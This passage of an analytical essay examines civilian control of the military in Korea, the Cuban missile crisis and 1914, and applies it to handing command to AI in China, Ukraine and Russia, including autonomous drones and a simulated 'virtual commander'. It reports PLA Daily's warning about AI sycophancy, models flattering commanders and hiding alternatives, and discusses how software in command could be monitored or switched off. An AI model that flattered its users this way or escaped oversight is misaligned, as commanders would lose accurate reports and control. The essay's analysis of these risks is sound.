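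Russia's published doctrine has moved towards allowing a faster nuclear response. Under the 2020 version, Russia may use nuclear weapons once it has reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way, and a 2024 amendment extends this to a mass launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig suspects that these passages are partly meant to keep an attacker uncertain, and he expects that Russia would still prefer to wait for explosions before retaliating. If he is wrong, a false alarm like that of 1983 would be more dangerous today, because Russian leaders would have to decide before any explosion had confirmed the attack.

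## Civilian control in the Korean War and the Cuban missile crisis

Political leaders also try to control much smaller decisions than a nuclear launch, such as which airfield to bomb or which ship to stop, because a local military success can defeat the political aims of a war. In 1951, during the Korean War, American bombers could have attacked Chinese aircraft at their bases just across the border in Manchuria. But General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the American armed services), told senators that China was holding back too. In testimony quoted on the blog ROK Drop, he said China had not used aircraft against American front-line troops, Korean ports or the American bases in Japan. A successful raid on Manchuria might have ended that restraint and done the United States more harm than good.

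### Principals, agents and monitoring

Peter Feaver, who named the always/never dilemma, treats civilian control as a principal-agent problem. A principal hires an agent to do a job, but the agent may have different aims and usually knows more about the work. In *Armed Servants* (2003), Feaver argues that when officers decide whether to obey, they consider whether civilians will catch and punish them if they don't. He calls it "working" when an officer does what civilians want and "shirking" when he does what he prefers instead, however much effort he puts into it.

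In a simplified version of the model, an officer disobeys if

b > p × c

where b is what he gains by getting his own way, p is the chance that civilians catch and punish him, and c is the cost of the punishment to him. If disobedience is worth 10 to him and punishment would cost him 50, he obeys only while the chance of punishment is above 20 per cent.

Civilians can raise p by monitoring officers more closely, but they are likely to monitor less when it is harder to do, as the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* explains. Monitoring takes time, because a civilian has to read a report and reply before the officer acts. The civilian also needs information from sources other than the officer. Monitoring works only if there is someone to punish who would mind being punished.

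Better technology makes it easier for civilian leaders to monitor the military, but it may not end the conflict between them. In *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, Coletta and Feaver (2006) expect officers who see their autonomy disappearing to bargain more over how many resources the president commits to a crisis.

### Truman and MacArthur

General Douglas MacArthur commanded the United Nations forces in Korea from Tokyo. On 24 October 1950 he ordered his commanders to drive north with all their forces. According to an official history on Korean War Online, this conflicted with the Joint Chiefs' instructions, which restricted the use of non-Korean troops near the Chinese and Soviet borders. Washington let the order stand. A month later a huge Chinese attack forced his troops to retreat.

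President Harry Truman wanted containment, which meant stopping communism in Korea without starting a general war. MacArthur wanted to widen the war against China. The Truman Library (1951) lists the messages and statements that led to his dismissal:

- **6 December 1950:** The Joint Chiefs sent MacArthur an order from Truman to clear any public statement on foreign or military policy with Washington.
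- **20 March 1951:** They told him that Truman was about to announce that the United Nations was ready to discuss a settlement. On the same day, MacArthur wrote to Joseph Martin, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, about "meeting force with maximum counter force".
- **24 March:** The New York Times printed a statement by MacArthur about China's military weaknesses. The chiefs reminded him of the December order.
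- **5 April:** Martin made the letter public in Congress.
- **11 April:** Truman relieved MacArthur of all his commands.

Truman called the letter "Rank insubordination" in his diary, as quoted in the Truman Library Institute's *This Day in History Truman Dismisses MacArthur*. But the documents he released concerned MacArthur's statements and contained no accusation of an unauthorised attack. MacArthur testified that he had carried out every directive to the best of his ability, according to a transcript in The Freeman, a magazine that took his side. His order of October 1950 makes that hard to accept. Still, Truman had good reason to care about statements, because a general who taunts the enemy while his president prepares to offer talks can ruin the offer.

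Punishing MacArthur hurt Truman politically. MacArthur came home to a hero's welcome and addressed a joint session of Congress eight days after his dismissal. Bessner and Lorber (2012) use his case in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* to examine when civilians punish officers, since there is little doubt that he was insubordinate. Truman had let one breach pass and answered another with a reminder, so MacArthur may have thought he was unlikely to be punished.

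In the same week, Truman delegated a decision that could have widened the war. American officers had counted about 800 aircraft on some 90 airfields in North Korea, Manchuria and northern China, and Bradley wanted the Joint Chiefs to be able to order retaliation once they determined that a major air attack had taken place. The British ambassador, Sir Oliver Franks, replied that ministers should make such a decision, while Admiral Forrest Sherman, the head of the US Navy, stressed the need for speed. *Memorandum of Conversation* (Nitze, 1951) records the exchange, and an editor's note adds that Truman approved the authority on 6 or 7 April. Nobody told MacArthur about it before his removal, and the note does not explain why.

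On 18 April Bradley said that the chiefs now had "authority to act in an emergency". He thought they could get a decision in Washington within 30 minutes if the attack came during the day. They would check with the president again if he was in the White House and consult the British if they could, but they would not wait 24 hours. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum on the Substance of Discussions* (1951), a State Department record of the meeting, also notes that MacArthur's successor, General Matthew Ridgway, had asked for authority to start withdrawing from Korea at his own discretion if the Soviet Union attacked. The chiefs told him to report and wait for instructions.

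Truman was therefore willing to delegate some decisions to nearby officers whom he trusted to check with him, but he dismissed a distant commander who pursued his own foreign policy.

### The blockade of Cuba

In October 1962, American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy chose to stop ships carrying weapons to the island, although the Joint Chiefs preferred to bomb the sites. On 19 October, General Curtis LeMay, by then head of the Air Force, told him that a blockade was "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich", according to History News Network.

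Kennedy called the blockade a "quarantine" because a blockade is legally an act of war. He also cared which ship the Navy stopped first. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, wanted it to be one that probably carried missiles, not a "baby food ship". A captain who stopped the nearest Soviet ship would have been doing his job properly, but he would have publicly embarrassed the president if it carried only baby food.

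On the evening of 23 October Kennedy asked Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, to review the Navy's procedures again. McNamara went to Flag Plot, the Navy's operations room, and questioned Admiral George Anderson, the head of the Navy. They argued, but the details are disputed. In the best-known version, from the journalist Elie Abel's 1966 book on the crisis, Anderson waved a manual of naval regulations at McNamara and told him it was all in there.

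Anderson gave a milder account 25 years later, in Pocalyko's *25 Years After Blink* (1987). He said that McNamara had asked questions in front of people who weren't cleared to hear the answers, so Anderson took him to an inner room and had the situation explained. As they left, Anderson told him "you go back to your office, and I'll go to mine", and learned only later that the remark had annoyed McNamara. Anderson dated the visit to 24 October, but journals that McNamara's and Gilpatric's assistants kept at the time put the argument at about 8.15 p.m. on the 23rd, according to the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012). McNamara visited several times in those two days, so later accounts may have merged different conversations.

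The controls are better documented than the quarrel. On the night of 24 October, McNamara ordered any ship that made contact with a Soviet vessel to call Anderson, who would call him, before taking any action such as boarding. Kennedy prohibited depth-charge attacks on Soviet submarines, then allowed practice charges, which were unlikely to damage the submarines, as a signal to surface. The Navy let a Soviet tanker through on 25 October and boarded a Lebanese freighter on Soviet charter the next day.

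Anderson thought this was interference. He complained that McNamara had wanted him to check every ship for a Russian-speaking officer after he had already given the order to an experienced admiral. But he conceded that McNamara's political signalling had caused the Navy no particular operational problems. Ships are slow enough for civilians to monitor. In the 20 minutes it might take to get an answer from Washington, a freighter at 15 knots covers five nautical miles.

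Late information about the Soviet ships was a bigger problem for Kennedy than the time it took to send orders. On the morning of 24 October, his advisers believed that two Soviet ships were within a few miles of the blockade line. *One Minute To Midnight* (Dobbs, 2008) shows from ship records that Khrushchev had ordered his missile-carrying ships to turn back more than 24 hours earlier, and that they were actually at least 500 nautical miles from the nearest American warship. Flag Plot learned at 10.40 a.m. that ships were turning around. Kennedy then ordered the aircraft carrier Essex not to engage them, and the order reached it by 11.

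The practice depth charges were also riskier than Kennedy knew. Washington had explained the signal to Moscow, but nobody passed the explanation on to the submarine crews, who were alarmed by the explosions around them. Their submarines carried nuclear torpedoes, so this small use of force could have started a nuclear exchange even though Kennedy had considered it personally and in detail.

In June 1963 Kennedy made Anderson ambassador to Portugal instead of reappointing him. Anderson had also clashed with McNamara over a fighter aircraft and military pay, so the blockade may not have been the only reason.

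### The reprisal that Kennedy withheld

On 23 October Kennedy approved a plan for responding if a U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, was lost over Cuba. If hostile action had clearly caused the loss, his advisers would recommend an immediate attack on the anti-aircraft missile site most likely responsible. McNamara could order the attack himself only if Kennedy was unavailable and the evidence was very clear (JFK Library's *Minutes of Meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* (1962)). Eight aircraft stood ready to destroy a site within two hours.

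A Soviet missile shot down a U-2 at about 11.20 a.m. Washington time on 27 October and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Kennedy and his advisers learned of this that afternoon. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, urged an attack on the site the next day, and McNamara said an invasion of Cuba had become almost inevitable. Kennedy decided to send reconnaissance planes again without fighter escort and to wait for the Soviet reply to his latest offer, according to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962).

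Some of the generals also opposed retaliation. When Taylor asked the other chiefs that evening whether they should destroy a missile site, LeMay said no, because "We have little to gain and a lot to lose". The Army's chief agreed, fearing that Khrushchev might fire a nuclear missile in reply. But the chiefs still wanted a major air strike on Cuba by Monday the 29th and an invasion a week later, according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27*.

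Kennedy had postponed the reprisal without ruling it out. At nine that evening he said the United States should destroy the anti-aircraft sites if the Soviets fired on American planes the next day and if he knew the result of the United Nations' talks with Moscow (JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962)). The next morning Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles from Cuba. In return, Kennedy promised publicly not to invade and secretly to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

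A plan that looked sensible on October 23 had become dangerous by October 27, because the two governments were close to a settlement and a strike would probably have killed Soviet soldiers. The plan's conditions mentioned neither. The plan did no harm because Kennedy had kept the final decision for himself and was available to make it.

### The Soviet officers who fired

Moscow had not ordered the attack on the U-2. The aircraft had flown near Soviet nuclear cruise missiles positioned to hit the American base at Guantanamo, and Soviet officers feared that its photographs would reveal the missiles. General Leonid Garbuz, the deputy commander of Soviet forces in Cuba, recalled that he and General Stepan Grechko, who ran the air defences, could not find their commander, General Issa Pliyev, or reach Moscow in time. Pliyev had repeatedly asked Moscow for permission to shoot down spy planes but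 had received no answer. Grechko thought for a moment and said, "let's take responsibility ourselves" (National Security Archive (2008)).

Speed only partly explains why Moscow did not make the decision to fire on the U-2. *Memorandum from S. P. Ivanov and R. Malinovsky to N. S. Khrushchev* (1962) reports that the plane had been over Cuba for 80 minutes when the missiles hit it. Moscow would have made the decision if communications had been faster or if it had answered Pliyev's earlier requests.

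The same officers had no authority to fire nuclear weapons. In September Rodion Malinovsky, the Soviet defence minister, had considered letting Pliyev use short-range nuclear missiles against an American invasion if he lost contact with Moscow, but never signed the order. During the crisis Malinovsky twice prohibited any nuclear use without Moscow's permission. On 26 October Pliyev asked for more freedom, and Moscow refused at once. Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, points out that the weapons had no locks, so Moscow depended on its officers' obedience.

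Soviet troops' rules of engagement allowed them to fire only at attacking aircraft, so Grechko and Garbuz broke an existing rule. Perhaps they took the nuclear ban more seriously because Moscow had just repeated it and because breaking it would have had much worse consequences.

Khrushchev was furious and ordered that nobody fire again without his direct permission. "Everything is hanging by a thread as it is," he said, according to History News Network's *October 27, 1962*. But Malinovsky (1962) rebuked Pliyev only mildly, telling him in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* that "you were too hasty". In Feaver's terms, Soviet control over anti-aircraft fire had failed because Moscow learned too late what its officers were doing and barely punished them afterwards.

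### The timetables of July 1914

Pocalyko writes that during the Cuban missile crisis Kennedy thought above all of the nations that had stumbled into a world war. In 1914 Europe's armies mobilised by calling up reservists and sending them to the frontiers by rail, on timetables that staff officers had prepared in peacetime. Germany expected to fight France and Russia at once, and planned to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia was fully ready. The plan required German troops to attack the Belgian city of Liège within days, so for Germany mobilising meant invading Belgium.

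Russia's leaders faced a similar problem. On 29 July Tsar Nicholas II approved general mobilisation, then replaced it with a partial one against Austria-Hungary after a telegram from Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany. His generals warned that a partial mobilisation would disrupt a later general one, and the next day he gave way and ordered general mobilisation.

On 1 August Wilhelm received a message from London suggesting that Britain might keep France out of the war. He told Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of an army that size. Wilhelm stopped the advance into Luxembourg for a few hours, but the message turned out to be a misunderstanding, and he let the original plan go ahead.

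The historian A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Time-Table* (1969) that railway schedules imposed the war on Europe's statesmen. Others doubt that the schedules were so binding. Marc Trachtenberg, in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914* (1990), argues that political leaders knew general mobilisation would lead to war and chose it. Hermann von Staab, a German railway officer, later wrote a book arguing that his department could have moved four of the seven German armies east within about two weeks. He was defending his department's reputation, but the army had kept a plan for a large eastern deployment until 1913, when Moltke dropped it.

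If von Staab was right, Moltke was wrong about what the railways could do. Wilhelm could not check Moltke's claim in an evening, because all his information came from the officer who wanted the plan carried out. The timetable limited him because he believed it did and because nobody had prepared an alternative. Kennedy had a blockade, an air strike and an invasion to choose from, and could delay any of them by a day.

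### What this means for machine command

Kennedy kept control in 1962 because waiting seemed less dangerous than acting, and his orders could reach the forces in time. Another night's delay exposed more pilots to Soviet fire and let work on the missile sites continue, but an attack might have started a nuclear war. Truman let the chiefs decide on retaliation because they thought the enemy's aircraft could do heavy damage within days. German leaders in 1914 believed that each lost day would help Russia. Leaders who fear losing control of escalation therefore have good reason to refuse to put machines in command, but they may do it if they fear delay more. The American memorandum of January 2026, for example, put speed ahead of caution.

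Leaders who distrust their officers could be tempted to replace them with machines that follow orders exactly. A program that followed Moscow's rules of engagement would not have fired on the U-2, but one with authority to carry out the American reprisal plan would have bombed a Soviet missile site that afternoon. Pocalyko describes how, after 1962, American rules for crises increasingly listed what a ship could do and prohibited everything else. The Navy had wanted rules that listed only what was forbidden and left the rest to the commander. Detailed lists of permitted actions are easier to turn into software, so civilians' efforts to control their officers could also make those officers easier to replace.

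Feaver's model works less well for software than for generals, because the threat of losing a career doesn't affect how software behaves. Leaders can only change it, switch it off or replace it. Truman could dismiss MacArthur overnight because Ridgway, who already commanded the American army in Korea, could take over at once. A government that let software run a campaign would also need officers who could take over from it at once.

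A war for survival might strengthen leaders' control over their officers. According to ACCORD's *Agency Theory*, the political scientist Michael Desch argues that civilian control is weakest when the threat is lowest. Germany in 1914 does not fit this pattern well, since its leaders felt gravely threatened and still deferred to the General Staff. Even if Desch is right, leaders with firm control over their generals could order them to delegate decisions to a machine. Their ability to reverse that order later would depend partly on preparations made before the war, including any plans for fighting without the machine.

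## China: party control of the army and AI in command

A Soviet marshal rejected an automatic trigger for nuclear retaliation, so caution about machines is not limited to democracies. China is a harder test of whether militaries will keep humans in command, because its leader, Xi Jinping, has been removing his most senior generals while the army develops AI to help with their work.

### How the party controls the army

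The People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Communist Party rather than to the Chinese state. The party has several ways of enforcing Mao Zedong's rule that "the Party commands the gun".

- **Political commissars** serve beside commanders and are responsible for loyalty and ideology. Larry Wortzel, an American specialist on the PLA, told The Washington Times (2025) that the two have equal authority.
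- **Party committees** in each larger unit, on which both the commander and the commissar sit, make the important decisions collectively. In an emergency the commander may act first and report to the committee afterwards.
- **Central approval** is necessary for any large operation. Only the Central Military Commission, the party body that runs the armed forces, may mobilise the army, according to Chen, in *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander*. Xi chairs the commission and has the final say.

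These arrangements exist to stop anyone with weapons from acting alone. A program with authority to start an attack would bypass the commissar, the committee and the chairman, so the party has a strong reason to reserve that authority for humans, especially those at the top.

But the same arrangements are slow, so the army could gain more from automation. If a committee needs 30 minutes for a decision and a single commander needs ten, software that needs one minute saves 29 minutes over the committee but only nine over the commander. Wortzel expects the dual structure to cause more trouble as AI requires "rapid, decentralized responses". The emergency rule is also a weak point, because in a fast war almost every decision could count as an emergency, and a commander who may act without his committee could let software act for him.

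CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* reports that some Chinese theorists believe humans and machines working together will greatly improve the PLA's centralised decision-making. Bresnick, in *China Bets Big on Military AI*, suspects that centralised habits will prevent the PLA from making full use of AI. Both could be right, since a headquarters can see more with AI and still be too slow to act on what it sees.

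### What Chinese military writers say about AI

Early Chinese writing on military AI included a version of the speed argument. *Battlefield Singularity*, a CNAS study (Kania 2017), found that some PLA thinkers expected a "singularity" in war, a point at which human thought could no longer keep up with combat.

Doubts became prominent soon afterwards. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* analyses 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics. They had practical worries: the PLA struggled to collect and manage military data, lacked the best sensors, had weak testing standards and might lose its communications in a major war. Many also feared that untrustworthy AI could start or escalate a war, kill civilians or attack friendly forces. These are largely the fears that American sceptics describe, even though China has no free press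 or independent courts. Most of the experts still wanted AI, provided they could trust it, because they saw it as a chance to catch up with the United States.

The official line is that humans decide and machines assist or carry out orders. Jaehwan Lim, a professor of international relations in Tokyo, measured how often the commission's newspaper, PLA Daily, repeats this. His paper, *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026), reports a search of more than 145,000 articles for key phrases. Articles that explicitly left the final decision or responsibility with a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles on AI rose from 967 to 2,513, so the share of these that affirmed human authority rose from about 4.7 to 6.1 per cent.

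The usual justification for human command is that only a human can bear responsibility for war. Lim found that writers defended human command on operational grounds over 20 times as often as they appealed to party control. He warns against reading too much into the ratio, because officers who praise the commander's judgement may also be protecting their own standing against politicians.

A PLA Daily article from 3 December 2026 calls human wisdom irreplaceable in wartime decisions, and another from November argues that AI has hidden uncertainty in every link of the chain rather than removing it from command. Sun Ailong and Li Chaofan (2026), also in PLA Daily, call the human the last and most important "gate" and want commanders to take back authority at once if a system's instructions conflict with the plan. They also worry that units acting by themselves could pursue destruction and cross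 political red lines, much as Kennedy worried about his navy in 1962.

Sun and Li mention that some commanders come to depend on the machine's output and may leave the final decision to it. If that is already happening, the steady repetition of the rule could suggest that officers are not following it.

Not everyone in the PLA stresses human control. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the Army Engineering University, wrote in a leading military journal that algorithms should produce the best plans and AI should automate decisions in real time. He may have meant only tactical decisions. In October a PLA Daily article opened with Friedrich Engels's remark that new technology changes how armies fight, often against their commanders' will. Engels carries authority in a Marxist party, and his remark supports the view that officers' reluctance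 will not matter much.

China's public statements are weaker evidence than these internal debates, because they are partly aimed at the United States. In March 2026 a defence ministry spokesman said that humans must control all relevant weapon systems, but he was answering a question about American pressure on AI companies (Xinhua, *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications*, 2026). On 17 July Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI must always be under human control (Xinhua, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance*, 2026). Thirteen days later he told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, that the PLA should make more use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" (Varma, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*, 2026). The two speeches are compatible if Xi wants people to command the machines that do the fighting.

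### The AI commander in the laboratory

Chinese researchers have put a machine in command, but only in simulated wars. A team led by the engineer Jia Chenxing built a "virtual commander" at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang. Chen reports that it had supreme command in large computer war games involving every branch of the PLA. The team modelled it on human commanders, copying their experience, ways of thinking and personality, including their flaws. It was confined to the laboratory and had no authority over real forces.

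Experienced strategists played many rounds with or against an earlier program, AlphaWar, without realising that it was a machine, according to Chen, in *Chinese AI plays war games like a human*. But it was worse than the best strategists at coordinating units and using weapons. Passing for a human is also weak evidence of skill in command, since many humans command badly. AI has improved a great deal since these experiments, so AlphaWar's weaknesses are a poor guide to what a new system could do.

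War games are also a poor test of command. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) points out that China's simulations lack the chaos of real combat. A program that learns to win under the designers' rules can still fail against an enemy who ignores them.

The rule that confines the AI commander is political, so better performance in the war games would not lift it. That makes the rule more durable than distrust based on a machine's mistakes, which fades as the machine improves. But the party leadership could change the rule at any time, and it would then have a system with experience of command in war games.

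### What the army is buying and using

Purchasing documents are the best public evidence of what the PLA wants. CSET's *China’s Military AI Wish List* examines thousands of requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. These include requests for decision-support systems, which propose plans or targets for a human to approve, and for software that combines data from many sensors. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul (2026), in *China’s AI Arsenal*, use similar documents to argue that the PLA is building prototypes quickly, including drone swarms that can find and attack targets together.

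A request shows that someone wanted a system, but not that a supplier delivered it or a commander relies on it. Official media provide some evidence of actual use. In July 2026 a PLA Daily reporter visited a unit whose engineers were upgrading a "digital staff officer" after taking part in exercises. Defense One (2025) includes a strike system from Norinco, a state arms maker, among those that "blur the line between human oversight and machine execution". Chen writes that drones and robotic dogs at the front are getting more freedom to move and fire, while humans still command at headquarters.

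On this evidence, China is automating from the bottom up, as the United States has done. No public source shows that the PLA lets software decide whether to start or widen a war, though outsiders would probably not know if it did. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* concludes that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI, and describes AI-enabled command as a distant prospect.

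### Why a ruler might prefer a machine

Every leader who relies on officers must watch them and be able to punish them. The problem is worse for an autocrat, because a disloyal general could overthrow him. Software has no faction, no family to enrich and no troops who admire it. A ruler who wants control might therefore give machines more authority, although sceptics expect the same motive to keep humans in command.

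Xi has shown that he distrusts his officers' ability as well as their loyalty. For about a decade, PLA media have repeated the "five incapables", a criticism that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or handle the unexpected. Makers of decision-support systems offer help with nearly all of these tasks.

The purges have strengthened the motive. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department, which plans operations. According to Lim, they were the last two men at the top with substantial operational experience. By August only Xi and Zhang Shengmin remained of the commission's seven members. Zhang Shengmin was a discipline inspector who had never commanded troops in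 the field. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts had permanent occupants.

Bresnick and colleagues write that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and may be tempted to use AI as an alternative to a "weak, inexperienced officer corps". Lim suggests that Xi may be betting that AI can repair the damage from his own purges.

The case is plausible but circumstantial. Nobody outside the leadership knows why Xi removed Zhang and Liu. Many of the PLA's AI projects also resemble American ones, as Bresnick and colleagues note, so a military can want such projects without distrusting its generals. Articles in PLA Daily give almost no support to the idea of replacing commanders, but its editors could hardly publish one saying that Xi prefers AI to his officers.

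### Why the machine may be no safer for the ruler

Although software cannot plot a coup, the people who maintain it can. Large armies are hard to take over partly because so many people have to cooperate. In an example with invented numbers, a general needs five other commanders to join a coup, and each is as likely to report him as to help. The chance that nobody reports him is about 3 per cent. If software commanded the troops and he needed only two engineers with access to it, the chance would be 25 per cent.

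A ruler could make the engineers watch one another or require several of them to approve each change, but he would then need commissars to supervise the engineers and would still have the problem he had hoped to escape. Xi has little reason to think the builders are more reliable than the generals. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) reports that the profile of Yang Wei, chief designer of China's J-20 fighter, disappeared from the Chinese Academy of Sciences website shortly after leading specialists in radar, nuclear engineering and missile guidance had run into trouble. A court gave the former chairman of the state aircraft company a suspended death sentence for corruption.

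An obedient AI system can also mislead its commander. In June 2026 PLA Daily warned of "AI sycophancy", the tendency of models to give users the answers they want, even false ones. *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) summarises the newspaper's concern that such models would confirm choices commanders had already made and hide the alternatives. This is especially dangerous for a ruler whose officers are afraid to contradict him, because the AI might otherwise have been his only source of bad news.

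Lim adds that the purges could corrupt the data. Frightened officers exaggerate how ready their units are, and a decision-support system treats those reports as facts. If six of ten brigades are ready for war and two others falsely report that they are, a plan that needs eight will look feasible. An experienced chief of staff would have the same reports but might know which commanders lie. The problem is smaller for systems that rely on sensors, such as those that track submarines.

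China's leaders know units falsify their readiness. Regulations issued at the end of 2025 warn against "false war-preparedness" and invented training results. PLA Daily also covers the quality of AI training data at length. Yet Lim found no article connecting the fear that purges create with the data that military AI would use. Officers may not see the connection, or they may know they cannot publish it. Either way, they cannot openly work on a solution.

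Even if the software were loyal and accurate, a ruler who used it to replace his generals would have to supervise it himself. If the software in each of the PLA's five theatre commands sent Xi one decision every ten minutes, he would have two minutes to review each decision, day and night. Unless he found generals he could trust to help, he would soon be approving decisions without reading them, as Hill and Gerras expect overloaded officers to do.

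A war for survival would make it harder for an autocrat to choose between delegating to officers and delegating to software. He can lose power to a foreign army or to his own, and his own army becomes more dangerous to him when a war goes badly. An officer might worry less about a court martial as the stakes rise, but the autocrat still fears losing control. That fear gives him a lasting reason to keep the largest decisions for himself. Whether he leaves the rest to officers or to software depends on which he fears more.

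## Ukraine and Gaza: human approval under wartime pressure

China has tested its military AI mainly in exercises and simulated wars, but Ukraine and Russia have used theirs in combat for years. Ukraine is also the closest current example of a war for survival. Its leaders believe that defeat could end the state, and it is short of soldiers. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* reports that front-line units have only 50 to 60 per cent of the troops they should have, and that one brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week. Ukraine is therefore a good place to check whether fear of defeat pushes armies to hand decisions to machines.

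The term "AI drones" may refer to machines that do very different jobs. The table separates three of these jobs from commanding operations and shows the situation in late 2026.

| Job | What the machine decides | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance for the last stretch | How to reach a target that a person chose | Common, and officials want it on every front-line drone | Standard on the cheap, mass-produced Molniya |
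| Interception of drones | When to hit an incoming drone | At least one type reportedly needs no approval for each shot | Unclear |
| Target selection | What to attack | Prohibited by official rules, though a developer describes a test in 2024 | Probably in combat since 2025 |
| Command of operations | Where to fight, with which forces and for what | People decide, with help from software | People decide, with help from software |

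### Jamming and the last stretch of flight

In Ukraine, operators lose control of drones more often because a radio link fails than because they think too slowly, which is the cause the speed argument assumes. An operator steers a small attack drone by watching video from its camera, and enemy jamming can drown out the signal as the drone nears its target. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey, who heads an American AI association, cites a Ukrainian commander's description of a zone about 25 km deep on each side of the front where drones make movement close to suicidal. Jamming routinely cuts the link inside that zone.

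The Russian and Ukrainian armies have worked since at least 2023 on drones that can finish an attack on their own, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

1. The operator finds a target on the video and locks on to it.
2. Software on the drone memorises the target's image and follows it, even if it moves.
3. If the link fails, the drone keeps steering towards the target and hits it without further instructions.

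A drone flying at 100 km an hour takes 18 seconds to cover the last 500 metres. That is long enough for a person to decide to call off the attack, but by then they have lost the link to the drone. They would need a better link to intervene, and deciding faster would not help.

Suppose jamming cuts the link to 60 of every 100 drones before they hit (the numbers here are invented). Without onboard guidance, at most 40 can reach their targets. Guidance that completes 80 per cent of the interrupted attacks raises the total to 88. The army more than doubles its hits without letting a machine choose any targets, so commanders who dislike delegation have little reason to object.

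Militaries can keep the operator in control until impact by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. But the cable adds weight, reduces the payload and limits how long the drone can fly (Bondar, 2026, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*). Militaries that keep human control this way give up range and explosive power rather than time.

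Onboard guidance is now common on both sides. Russia's Molniya, a foam and plywood aircraft, at first cost about $300, and every mass-produced version has basic onboard guidance. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, against roughly 400 Lancets, a more sophisticated drone that costs around $50,000. The Ukrainian news site ForUA (2026) reported in August that more than 200 companies in Ukraine develop or make drones that use AI, and that the Defence Ministry wants machine vision on every drone at the front.

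Ukraine also relied on software guidance in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia. Operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens, and software could adjust the path of a drone that lost its signal, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

The operator still chooses the target but may lose the chance to reconsider. If an ambulance stops beside the target after the link has failed, nobody can turn the drone away. The Molniya's software makes this worse because it follows contrast and movement and cannot identify the type of object.

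### Automatic interception

Reaction time does matter for interceptor drones, which serve a similar purpose to the automatic guns on ships. Ukraine's Octopus finds and destroys Russian drones in the air without a person approving each interception, according to The Cipher Brief. The article makes the usual argument for automatic point defence, that waiting for approval in a mass attack could lead to deaths.

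*Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that the Defence Ministry has a stricter rule, which prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a human to verify targets in the final stages of interception. Both accounts can be right only if someone confirms that the target is hostile before Octopus takes over, or if the ministry makes an exception.

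The article also reports that interceptors account for nearly 30 per cent of the aircraft and drones that Ukraine shoots down, and that their success rate reaches 95 per cent at best when AI assists them. A planned battery of 64 interceptors would need people only at the last step, "for now" (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Like a Phalanx crew, its operator would have only seconds to decide whether to approve.

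### Machines that select targets

The clearest Ukrainian claim of a machine choosing whom to kill comes from one man, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a drone company. In June 2026 he told New Scientist about a test two years earlier near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. Ten small drones flew to a set area in what he called "Terminator mode", with no link to an operator, and attacked whatever their software recognised. People then flew other drones over the area and saw that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck.

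Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Kokhanovskyy sells drones, so he may benefit from the publicity, but he also said that his company had not repeated the trial, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. If he is right, a country fighting for its existence had access to the technology in 2024, and his company stopped after one trial. That would be consistent with institutional restraint, but also with a weapon that worked badly, since ten drones accounted for only two soldiers and a truck.

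Later reports are harder to interpret. *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, says that Ukrainian Hornet drones hit supply routes to Crimea in June "without human intervention". But it also says they were programmed to lock on to targets, so people may have chosen what to attack before launch. In October the Ukrainian service of Radio Svoboda (2026) ran a report headlined "Found it, struck it. Already without an operator". But the soldier it quotes describes more limited software that spots a target a kilometre away, before he can see it, and marks it with a box on his screen.

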